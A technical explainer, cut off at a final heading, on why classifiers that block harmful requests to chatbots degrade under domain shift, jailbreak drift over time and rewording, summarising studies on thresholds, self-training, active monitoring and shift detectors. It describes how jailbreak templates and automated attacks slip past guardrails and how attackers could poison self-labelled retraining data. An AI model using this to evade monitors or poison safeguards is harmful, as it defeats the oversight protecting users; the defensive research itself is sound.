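# Why guardrails against harmful requests degrade in new domains, over time and under rewording

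## How guardrails classify requests and what can shift

A guardrail is a classifier, separate from the language model, that decides whether to allow a request or the model's reply to it. Companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants use guardrails because training the model to refuse harmful requests has not been enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings that make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and a guardrail gives the company a second chance to catch them.

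Developers build a guardrail on one collection of requests, which never exactly matches the requests people later send. People write about other subjects and in other languages, some reword harmful requests on purpose, and companies have different rules on what counts as harmful. Distribution shift is any such difference between the requests used to build a classifier and the requests it receives in use. A guardrail that made few errors on its developers' test set may make many more after a shift, and how many more depends on what has changed.

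### From text to score to decision

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a clear example of these steps. It is a guard model, meaning a guardrail made by fine-tuning a language model for this one task. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe an input with four parts: a policy, which lists risk categories and describes what each one forbids; an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply; the conversation; and the format of the answer. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates.

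Behind that one word there is a number. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, so developers can read off how far the model leans towards "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write out the usual calculation. If $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$ are the model's raw outputs for the two label words, the score of a text $x$ is

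$$s(x) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The last step is the threshold, written $\tau$. The guardrail blocks the text if $s(x) > \tau$ and otherwise lets it through.

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the text is harmful only if the model is calibrated, so that its verdicts at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For judging requests, WildGuard had the smallest gap, at 14.4 percentage points, but its gap on a collection of jailbroken requests was 34.9 points. Most of the models they plotted gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Developers therefore have to use data to pick a threshold instead of relying on what the score seems to mean.

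Developers choose the threshold in different ways. *DecipherGuard* (2025) uses a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and sets the threshold so that the filter flags no more than about 1% of a sample of safe prompts. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, uses the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 harmful requests, in order to catch about 95%. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guardrail for Bangla, refuses requests that score 0.43 or more and sends the remaining uncertain ones to review, with an alternative threshold of 0.35 for deployments that need to catch more. In all four cases the developers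 set the threshold from one sample of scores and keep it even if later requests produce different scores.

Many guardrails for replies compute a score after every token while the main model is still writing, so they also need a rule for when to stop the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) stops it after one token with a very high score or two in a row with somewhat lower scores. Rules that wait for a long run of suspicious tokens do well on test sets full of long harmful answers, but they miss short ones, which end before the run is long enough. Most test sets contain few short harmful answers, so these misses barely affect the overall result.

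### Guard models, prompted judges and probes

Training sets for guard models have grown a good deal since Llama Guard, whose developers had 13,997 labelled prompts and replies and kept a quarter for evaluation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of models that covers 119 languages and dialects and was trained on more than 1.19 million examples, some with human labels and some synthetic. A guard model's strictness also depends partly on the ratio of safe to unsafe examples its developers choose. When the Qwen Team doubled that ratio from an even split, the model became more permissive and reclassified some borderline test cases from unsafe to safe.

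A developer can prompt a general language model to judge requests without training it for the task. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) gives an example prompt that contains the policy and the request, and instructs the model to return only "Safe" or "Unsafe". Kramár and colleagues regard large general models as inherently more robust to distribution shift, because what they can recognise is not defined by a narrow training set. However, checking every conversation with a judge as capable as the main model could double computing costs. If the judge returns only a verdict, the developer also has no threshold to adjust.

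A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes anyway while processing a request. Schwarz's main probe is one of the simplest kinds. He averages the activations of 100 harmful requests and of 100 harmless ones, takes the difference between the averages as a direction, and scores a new request by how far its activations extend along that direction. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction reflect whether the instruction is harmful, even in some cases where a jailbreak gets the model to comply. A guardrail they derived from this signal matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B across the jailbreak methods they tested.

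Probes are attractive because they cost so little to run. Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted judge. They also combine the two in a cascade, which passes requests when the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks them when it is above an upper one, and sends the rest to the judge. With the judge handling fewer than one request in ten, the cascade had a lower weighted error than the judge alone, although the error bars overlap at most settings.

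### How researchers count the errors

Comparing a guardrail's decisions with the correct labels gives four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful requests the guardrail blocks, and false negatives (FN) are harmful requests it lets through. False positives (FP) are harmless requests it blocks, and true negatives (TN) are harmless requests it lets through. The usual measures are calculated from these counts, except AUC, which uses the guardrail's scores directly.

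| Measure | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | Share of harmful requests that get through | FN / (TP + FN) |
| Recall, or detection rate | Share of harmful requests that the guardrail blocks | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Precision | Share of blocked requests that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) |
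| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) |
| AUC | Chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties as half | P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀), where s₁ is the harmful score and s₀ the harmless one |

*SafeRI* (2026) tests a classifier that monitors a model's replies, using pairs of safe and unsafe openings to the same prompts. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier had a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.920, for an F1 of 0.902.

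Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one class of requests, so they stay the same when the proportion of harmful requests changes. Precision and F1 depend on both classes, so they change with that proportion. AUC measures how well the scores rank harmful requests above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold, so a guardrail with an excellent AUC can still block the wrong requests if its threshold is too high or too low.

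### What can change between building and use

Let $x$ be the text of a request and $y$ its correct label, harmful or harmless. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ states how often each combination of text and label occurs, and probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected the many names researchers had given to changes in this distribution and sorted them by which factor changes.

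Input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. Users send different texts, but the correct label for any given text stays the same. New subjects, new languages and longer conversations all cause input shift. It can reduce a classifier's accuracy because real classifiers only approximate the true rule, and an approximation that is good on texts like the training examples may be poor elsewhere. A classifier may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what makes a request harmful.

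A policy shift is a form of concept shift in which $P(y \mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ can stay the same. The new rules give the same request a different correct label. Inan and colleagues created such cases during training by deleting from the policy the categories that an example violated and changing its label to "safe". Only tests can show whether a guard model that reads its policy as input will follow an unfamiliar one.

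Qwen3Guard's results show the effect of differing rules. It can label a request "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and controversial requests count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. On Aegis, a public set of labelled requests, the largest model has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another such set, it has 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The two datasets also contain different texts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of policy. But within each dataset, switching modes changed only the treatment of controversial cases, and this moved F1 by about 14 or 15 points, in opposite directions on the two sets.

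Base-rate shift comes from the other way of splitting the distribution. $P(y)$ changes, meaning that harmful requests become rarer or more common, while harmful requests as a group and harmless requests as a group look the same as before. This is the one change with a standard repair. As *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, Bayes' theorem converts the old probabilities into new ones. If the share of harmful requests was $\pi$ in the training data and is $\pi'$ in live traffic, then

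$$\text{new odds of harm} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a calibrated guardrail, trained on equal numbers of both classes, gives a request a score of 0.98, which means odds of 49 to 1 that the request is harmful. If only one live request in a thousand is harmful, the factor on the right is 1/999, and the probability that this request is harmful falls to about 5%. The correction requires calibrated scores and a good estimate of $\pi'$, and developers often have neither. No comparable formula exists for concept shift, because the relationship between text and label has changed in an unknown way.

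Real traffic doesn't fit these categories neatly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues link each way of splitting the distribution to a causal direction. In fraud detection the behaviour determines the label, while in medical diagnosis the disease, which is the label, causes the symptoms. Both directions apply to guardrails, because the policy assigns a label to the text, but a person who wants to do harm writes the text because of that aim. Schwarz treats the label as depending on the text, the intent behind it and the context of use, such as whether a security analyst is authorised to take apart a piece of malware, but a classifier usually gets only the text.

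If a guardrail starts blocking twice as many requests, the cause may be more harmful requests or new harmless ones that score high. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate base-rate shift from covariate shift. Someone has to label a sample or bring in outside knowledge. Both factors can also change at once, a problem that Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) considered impossible to solve.

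### Attackers make the distribution depend on the classifier

Adversarial variation means deliberately changing the wording or form of a harmful request so that a guardrail fails to recognise it. In the notation above, it resembles input shift, because the text changes but the request remains just as harmful. It differs in that attackers change their wording in response to a new filter, whereas a hospital's new diagnostic program does not change its patients' symptoms.

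Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a formalism for this kind of feedback. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the classifier. Standard theory assumes a fixed distribution $D$ and looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest expected loss on it, $\text{Risk}(\theta, D)$. Here the distribution becomes a function, $D(\theta)$: the data that appear once the developer has deployed $\theta$. The quantity that matters is then $\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$, and it splits into two parts. With $\phi$ for the classifier that was running when the developer collected the data,

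$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

A test set collected before deployment estimates the first term but contains no information about the bracket, which is the extra loss from people's reaction to the new classifier. When those people are attackers, the bracket is likely to be positive.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a model retrained on new attacks soon faces the same problem again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a theorem under which repeated retraining settles down if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the data distribution reacts only weakly to changes in the classifier. Fine-tuned language models do not have convex losses, and attackers who hunt for gaps react strongly. The basic theory also assumes that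 deploying the same classifier twice produces the same data, but attackers remember what worked. The theorem therefore helps identify which conditions fail for guardrails, but gives little reason to expect that retraining will stabilize them.

A fixed list of old jailbreaks falls between an ordinary input shift and an adaptive attack. For the guardrail under test, it is closer to an ordinary input shift, because attackers wrote the jailbreaks against other systems. Adaptive attackers see how this particular guardrail responds and change their next attempt, so good results on the list don't show that it will stop them.

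### An invented example: the same threshold in a new domain

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a guardrail's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, and its scores for harmful requests follow one with mean 4. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The scores are not probabilities, so they can fall below 0 or above 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, so that only 1% of harmless requests score above it. The mean score for harmful requests is 1.67 standard deviations above the threshold, so the guardrail catches about 95% of them.

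The guardrail now moves to a specialised field, with its classifier and threshold unchanged. Harmless questions there contain more alarming-sounding words, so their mean score rises to 1. Harmful questions use technical terms that the training data lacked, so their mean score falls to 3.

| Situation | Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original domain | 2.33 | 95% | 1% | 0.998 |
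| New domain, old threshold | 2.33 | 75% | 9% | 0.92 |
| New domain, threshold raised | 3.33 | 37% | 1% | 0.92 |
| New domain, threshold lowered | 1.33 | 95% | 37% | 0.92 |

The false negative rate has gone from 5% to 25%, and the false positive rate has risen about ninefold, to 9%. Moving the threshold can restore either original rate, but only by making the other much worse, because the two curves now overlap more. If both means had instead moved up by one, to 1 and 5, the false positive rate would still have risen to 9%, but the overlap would not have changed, and a new threshold of 3.33 would have restored both original rates. A drop in AUC indicates that recalibration will not be enough.

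Schwarz's experiment shows both problems in practice. He trained probes for five language models, using broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, then tested them with the thresholds unchanged. The probes blocked 0 to 1.2% of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest. He then tried 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, with each pair sharing a topic and a similar form. The probes still caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones. AUC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs.

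When new thresholds were chosen on part of the pairs and tested on the rest, the two error rates still averaged between 23 and 33%, so the scores did overlap. Unlike in the invented example, detection held up and nearly all the damage fell on legitimate users. The collection is small, language models generated the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed the labels by hand, although an automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels across his full set of 450 pairs. A few doubtful labels are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

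### An invented example: the same guardrail with fewer attacks

This second invented example keeps the scores the same and changes only how common harmful requests are. A service receives a million requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its guardrail detects 98% of harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it blocks 980 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful, is 980 / 10,970, or about 9%.

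If harmful requests fall to 0.01% of traffic, the guardrail blocks 98 of them along with 9,999 harmless ones, and precision drops to about 1%, even though the detection rate and the false positive rate have not changed. A reviewer who reads the blocked requests would find almost all of them harmless and could easily conclude that the classifier had deteriorated.

For the same reason, many published F1 scores are a poor guide to how a guardrail will perform on live traffic. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, this guardrail would have an F1 of 0.98. On the million requests with 1,000 harmful ones, its F1 is 0.16. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% at that base rate, and to about 0.01% at the lower one. Kramár and colleagues therefore give heavy weight to false alarms in ordinary traffic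 when they choose a threshold, even though a higher threshold lets more attacks through.

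## A fixed jailbreak detector over ten months

Users share jailbreaks on forums, companies train their models to refuse them, and people write new ones. A guardrail whose training ended in March therefore faces different attacks by December, even if no attacker has studied it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured the effect of this change with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month and tested it on the next nine.

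### Building a stream of dated attacks

The study covers universal jailbreaks, reusable templates into which a user can insert almost any harmful request. It excludes multi-message attacks, jailbreaks written for one specific request, and attacks found by automated search. The classifier is meant to recognise jailbreaks, so a plainly harmful request without one is labelled "harmless" here.

Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted them up or down. The Internet Archive holds 188 snapshots of the site from the period, and these gave Piet and colleagues 76 usable templates with vote counts. Votes show what people liked but not how often anyone used it, so the researchers simulated the use. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks. Each draw had an even chance of coming from a novice, who takes whatever is popular, or from an experienced user,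 who takes whatever is gaining votes fastest. If $v_i$ is the number of upvotes minus downvotes for template $i$, the two kinds of user give it the weights

$$\phi_i^{\text{novice}} = \max(v_i, 0), \qquad \phi_i^{\text{experienced}} = \max\!\left(\frac{dv_i}{dt}, 0\right)$$

and each picks template $i$ with probability $\phi_i / \sum_j \phi_j$. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old template has 300 votes and gains one a day, while a new one has 100 and gains nine a day. Novices pick the old one 75% of the time and experienced users 10% of the time, so it makes up about 43% of the draws.

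This procedure produced 3,000 jailbreaks. Another 900 came from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places. Its labels were too loose for training a detector, so the researchers filtered and manually reviewed its 2,674 distinct prompts and kept about a third. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a log of real conversations with a public chatbot. The researchers found 54 unmarked jailbreaks in it. They then filled nearly every template with a different harmful request, so that a classifier could not succeed by memorising the requests.

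In the resulting stream, a few templates account for a large share of the jailbreaks for some weeks, and then their share falls as newer templates become more common. This is input shift, as described in the previous section.

### What nine months did to the classifier

Piet and colleagues made the classifier, a guard model, by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% in the last month.

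At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the study's classifier missed 4.2% of jailbreaks on average over the whole test period and 5.5% in the last month. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 2.0% on average and 2.5% in the last month.

The classifier's performance fell over the months because the requests changed, not because the classifier itself had decayed. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested guardrails on successive waves of jailbreaks and found that a guardrail without updates scored the same on any given wave at every time step.

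The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. When Piet and colleagues repeated the training ten times with different random seeds, the averages for the fixed classifier had a margin of two percentage points either way. The last-month figures come from a single run and rest on few prompts. A false positive rate of 0.1% on 19,650 harmless requests means about 20 false alarms, so a few odd requests can move the threshold. The last month contains perhaps 400 jailbreaks, so a miss rate of 5.5% means around 20 misses. Since the simulation reuses each template about 40 times on average, one or two unfamiliar templates could account for most of them.

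A figure measured at a fixed false positive rate also applies only if the operator can hold that rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a threshold set on a curated dataset of harmless prompts may give a very different rate on real users' traffic.

Meta's ready-made PromptGuard missed 13.1% of the same jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. Using it would have let more jailbreaks through than leaving the home-made classifier unchanged for nine months.

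As a guardrail ages, it can also block more harmless requests. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, followed a guardrail that the security company Sangfor put into service on 30 March 2026. It caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling, a subject its training had not covered. When requests came in an unfamiliar role-play style, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. Sangfor's staff picked these cases because the guardrail was failing on them, so the rates do not describe its traffic as a whole. They do suggest that an unfamiliar style can make a guardrail block harmless requests, which the 2023 stream could hardly reveal because Piet and colleagues discarded the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub. They did so because those prompts, many of them role-play, did not look like ordinary chatbot use, but such prompts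 would have been among the harmless requests most likely to set off a jailbreak detector.

### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

The obvious remedy is to keep labelling new requests and retraining. Doing this by hand every week is expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training, in which the classifier supplies the labels:

1. People label the first month of requests, and the developer trains a classifier on them.
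2. For the next week, that classifier labels every request that arrives as a jailbreak or not.
3. The developer adds the week's requests to the training set and treats the predicted labels as correct.
4. The developer trains a new classifier on everything collected so far and uses it for the following week.

With these weekly rounds, the average miss rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 4.2% to 0.3%. Retraining every week on human labels for every request gave the same 0.3%, so human labelling after the first month made no measurable difference in this experiment.

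A classifier can learn from its own labels if each week's new jailbreaks are similar enough to earlier ones that it still labels most of them correctly, though with less confidence. Training on those labels makes it more confident about the new wording, and the next week's jailbreaks again differ only slightly from those it has just learned. Without the weekly updates between February and December, it would have to label many requests it could not recognise.

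*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) works out the theory for simple linear classifiers. It also gives the example of a classifier that sorts photographs of American high school seniors by gender. Trained on pictures from 1905 to 1935, the classifier was 98% accurate on that period and 75% accurate on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Accuracy on the later pictures rose to 77% with self-training directly on them, and to 84% with self-training through the years in between.

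Their main theorem limits how much one round can go wrong. Let $L$ be the old classifier's loss on the old data, a measure that counts unconfident answers as well as wrong ones. Let $\rho$ be the furthest that examples of either class move between rounds, and $1/R$ the margin, the distance the training tries to keep between examples and the decision boundary. If $\rho$ is smaller than the margin, the new classifier's loss $L'$ on the new data satisfies

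$$L' \le \frac{2}{1 - \rho R}\,L + \alpha^* + \text{sampling error}$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the loss of the best possible classifier of this kind. If examples move by half the margin, the factor in front is 4, and as the movement approaches the full margin it grows without limit. This is why small steps matter. But the factor never drops below 2, so over the 39 or so weekly rounds in nine months the guarantee becomes worthless. Kumar and colleagues also assume that the share of each class stays constant, which real traffic does not respect.

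The theory therefore explains why slow drift helps, but it doesn't predict how well self-training did on the jailbreaks. One likely reason for the better result is that Piet and colleagues kept all earlier data in the training set, including the month of human labels, while the method in the theorem trains only on each round's new data.

In other fields, drift can be too fast for yearly retraining to keep up. *DRIFT* (2026) examines classifiers that recognise web addresses generated by malware. These classifiers missed far more of the addresses as the time between training and testing grew, and retraining them every year helped only briefly.

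### When the labels go wrong

Piet and colleagues looked for the point at which self-training stops working and soon found it. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate.

| Classifier and first labels | Retraining interval | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, one month | Weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3B, one week | Weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
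| Llama 3B, one week | Monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3B, one week | Every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| TinyLlama, one month | Weekly | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3B with only its last layer trained, one month | Weekly | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

With one week of human labels instead of four, self-training left the classifier slightly worse than no retraining, and retraining less often made it worse still. Self-training did better at a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the classifier that started with one week of labels and retrained weekly missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, against 4.5% for the fixed classifier. Retraining only on the half of the data the classifier was least certain about also failed, with 2.2% missed. Uncertain requests are the most informative when a person labels them, but a classifier is also most likely to mislabel them.

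Human labels worked in every row, so the weaker classifiers needed only correct labels to learn from the new requests.

Self-labelling reinforces errors when a new kind of attack scores so low that the classifier marks most examples as harmless. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained classifier on two automated attacks that were absent from their stream, AutoDAN and GCG, which both search for text that makes a model comply. It caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts. If these prompts had arrived in live traffic, the next retraining would have used about nine in ten of them as harmless examples. An attacker who knew about the weekly retraining could send such prompts to corrupt the training data.

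The share of attacks in the traffic matters too. The 2023 stream has one jailbreak for every five harmless requests. Suppose instead that a service receives a million requests a week, including 1,000 jailbreaks, and labels them with a classifier that catches 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier would correctly label 997 jailbreaks but also label 999 harmless requests as jailbreaks, so about half of the new "jailbreaks" in the training set would be harmless. Piet and colleagues did not test a base rate this low.

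Sangfor's system deals with some of these problems by having staff start each round of retraining. They confirm that a new threat is real and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples based on these, and the system retrains the guardrail from its base model on the data from all rounds so far. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps by the company's own criteria. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work for Sangfor, keep the human check because it makes the training data harder to poison.

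Their results also show why automatically flagging unusual-looking requests is a poor substitute for that check. The guardrail's F1 on false claims about territorial sovereignty rose from 21.6 to 99.0 after its update. The method from *AdaptiveGuard*, which updates a guardrail when requests look unlike its training data, scored 18.8. The false claims read like ordinary text, so the method never flagged them. Each update mostly improved detection of the threat it targeted. After five rounds on other threats, the F1 on harmful requests disguised in mathematical notation had risen only from 58.0 to 68.7. A round on those requests then raised it to 97.0.

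### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

Self-training depends on new attacks resembling old ones, so Piet and colleagues added a second method, active monitoring, that does not rely on an attack's wording. It tests whether a suspicious template makes a model answer harmful requests in general.

After the model replies, a moderation tool checks the reply for harm. If it finds the reply harmful, a language model separates the template from the request inside it, which it managed in 95% of test cases. The monitor then inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each from a different category of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B, an open model. If five or more of the categories appear in the replies, the monitor classifies the template as a jailbreak.

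Counting categories of harmful replies separates universal jailbreaks from prompts that produced only one bad answer. A long prompt written for a single purpose usually produces the same kind of harmful reply whatever the monitor inserts into it, so it counts for only one category.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful reply from the model. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, including those that failed. Piet and colleagues consider the first figure the relevant one, because a failed jailbreak does little damage. But they judged success on Mistral-7B, whose weak safety training they blame for some false alarms. A monitor built this way would miss a jailbreak that fails on Mistral-7B but succeeds on a company's own model, and it could just as easily flag one that succeeds only on Mistral-7B.

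The method did much better than the self-trained classifier on the two automated attacks:

| Attack | Share that drew a harmful reply | Active monitoring, of all prompts | Self-trained classifier, of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 77% | 40% | 9% |
| GCG | 74% | 59% | 12% |

Active monitoring also caught some of the classifier's ordinary misses. In the 2023 stream, 57% of the jailbreaks that got past the classifier drew a harmful reply, and active monitoring found three quarters of these. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months, as expected of a method that does not learn from wording.

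The monitor adds delay and computing time because it needs a reply before it can start, and then ten more for every suspicious prompt. It also raises false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, which is too many for automatic retraining. The researchers suggest using it to flag new attacks for human analysts, who could then add examples to the classifier's training set.

### How much the 2023 stream can show

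The drift in this stream is slow partly because of how the researchers built it. Half of the simulated users choose templates by total votes, which change slowly, so old templates stay in the stream long after their popularity peaks. A different mix of novices and experienced users would have changed the speed of the drift, and Piet and colleagues had no usage data to check the even split. Templates also enter the stream only on the day they received the most net votes, when they were already well known. The 900 real prompts from JailbreakHub don't have this problem, but the researchers report no separate results for them.

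The two classes also come from different places, with nearly all the jailbreaks coming from websites for sharing them and all the harmless requests coming from a chatbot's log. A classifier could do well by learning what the templates on those websites look like, which is the kind of shortcut described in the previous section. That would help explain how a model trained on one month of data could start with a miss rate of 0.2%.

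Piet and colleagues state two further assumptions. The first is that policies do not shift, although companies do revise their rules. The second is that attackers do not know about the detector, or at least do not write jailbreaks to evade it. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% occurred while attackers were targeting ChatGPT and similar services. Anthropic's tests, discussed later, show how a filter performs when attackers target it directly.

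Finally, the data are from 2023, when a widely shared template could still get a leading chatbot to answer nearly anything. Attacks and models have changed since then, and the automated searches that the study set aside as rare and resource-intensive have become standard in tests of guardrails. The figures are evidence that a fixed classifier becomes less effective over time even against people who aren't trying to evade it, but they are a poor guide to how fast that would happen now.

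### Noticing that an attack is new

A developer who cannot label everything can watch the guardrail's scores for signs that the attacks have changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the distribution of the most recent scores with a fixed reference sample and raised an alarm when the two differed too much. The monitor caught 86.8% of the artificial shifts in the test without a false alarm on matching streams that had no shift. But the reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so an alarm may only mean that harmful requests have become more common, not that the classifier is making more mistakes. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms rose more than fivefold unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

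In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026), Qian, Cui and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether any known attack method explains the recent prompts in a stream of attacks. They call an attack method used against a particular model a source. The detector should not raise an alarm when attackers switch from one known source to another, only when the recent prompts fit no known source.

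Their main detector, Persist-3, reads the model's internal activations for each prompt and measures how far they lie from the typical activations of every known source. It then converts each distance into a conformal p-value, which is a rank among examples set aside for calibration. If source $k$ has $n_k$ such examples, then

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of examples at least as far from source } k \text{ as } x}{n_k + 1}$$

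A p-value of 0.02 means that only about 2% of known prompts from that source are at least as unusual as this one. A single prompt can be unusual by chance, so Persist-3 averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts, separately for each source. It keeps the smallest average, which measures the evidence against the best-fitting source, and raises an alarm when this value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

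When prompts come from a known source, the average for that source is usually around 1. The threshold in the main experiment was 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.08 under the best-fitting source. The detector chooses the best-fitting source after averaging, so a single source has to fit all ten prompts. A switch between two known sources can therefore cause a false alarm while the window contains prompts from both. Once twelve prompts from the new source have arrived, the old ones no longer affect the decision.

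The conformal method offers several guarantees of different strengths. If new prompts from a known source behave like random draws from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the chance that a prompt's p-value for that source is at most 0.05 is itself at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution. Assuming also that prompts are independent, Qian and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of a false alarm at any one moment, provided the threshold is above the average evidence a known source produces against itself. However, they choose the actual threshold from validation data, so the theorem does not guarantee any particular false alarm rate for it.

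For detection, let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the average evidence against the nearest known source exceeds the threshold. With $K$ known sources, a window of $W$ prompts, $L$ consecutive crossings required and $b = \log(n+1)$ for the largest calibration set, the chance of an alarm once the new attack fills the window is at least

$$1 - LK\exp\!\left(-\frac{2W\Delta^2}{b^2}\right)$$

The chance of detection approaches one slowly as the window grows. With illustrative values of eight known sources, 100 calibration examples for each, and $\Delta = 1$, the formula requires a window of 59 prompts to guarantee 90% detection. The experiments used a window of ten. The formula gives no guarantee for a new attack whose p-values look like those of a known source, and no detector that relies on the p-values could find it.

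The experiments used eleven attack methods and four open models, and treated one attack method at a time as unknown. In streams of 1,000 prompts where the new attack started at prompt 501, Persist-3 detected 46% of the changes, and SR-DKW, a comparison method that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source. The detection rates are very uncertain (34 to 63% for Persist-3) because the experiments covered only eleven attack methods. Qian and colleagues also call the evaluation exploratory because they designed it after seeing earlier results on unseen attacks.

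The researchers then added the detectors to two existing defences and replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream to stricter review. Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's classifier, stopped 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 37.4%, and adding SR-DKW raised it to 40.0%. The other defence, MTK, stopped 39.7% alone, 47.1% with Persist-3 and 49.7% with SR-DKW. These gains assume that the stricter review always prevents the harmful reply. They also could not have been negative, because an extra reason to escalate can only add interceptions. A better test is the share of additional reviews that caught an attack that would have succeeded, which was between five and eight in every 100.

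All of these streams consist of attack prompts, so the false alarm rates don't measure how often the detector would flag ordinary users. Qian and colleagues make no claim about harmless traffic or attackers who watch the detector and adjust, and they do not compare their method with self-training or active monitoring. To use the method on a live service, an operator would first have to separate the attacks from everything else. If the existing guardrail did this, the new attacks it missed would never reach the detector. The operator would also have to recalibrate when the main model changes, because the distances depend on that model's activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes this problem for probes, where a model update can shift the scores of harmless prompts while the threshold stays fixed.

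## Newly worded requests and the prompts of real attackers

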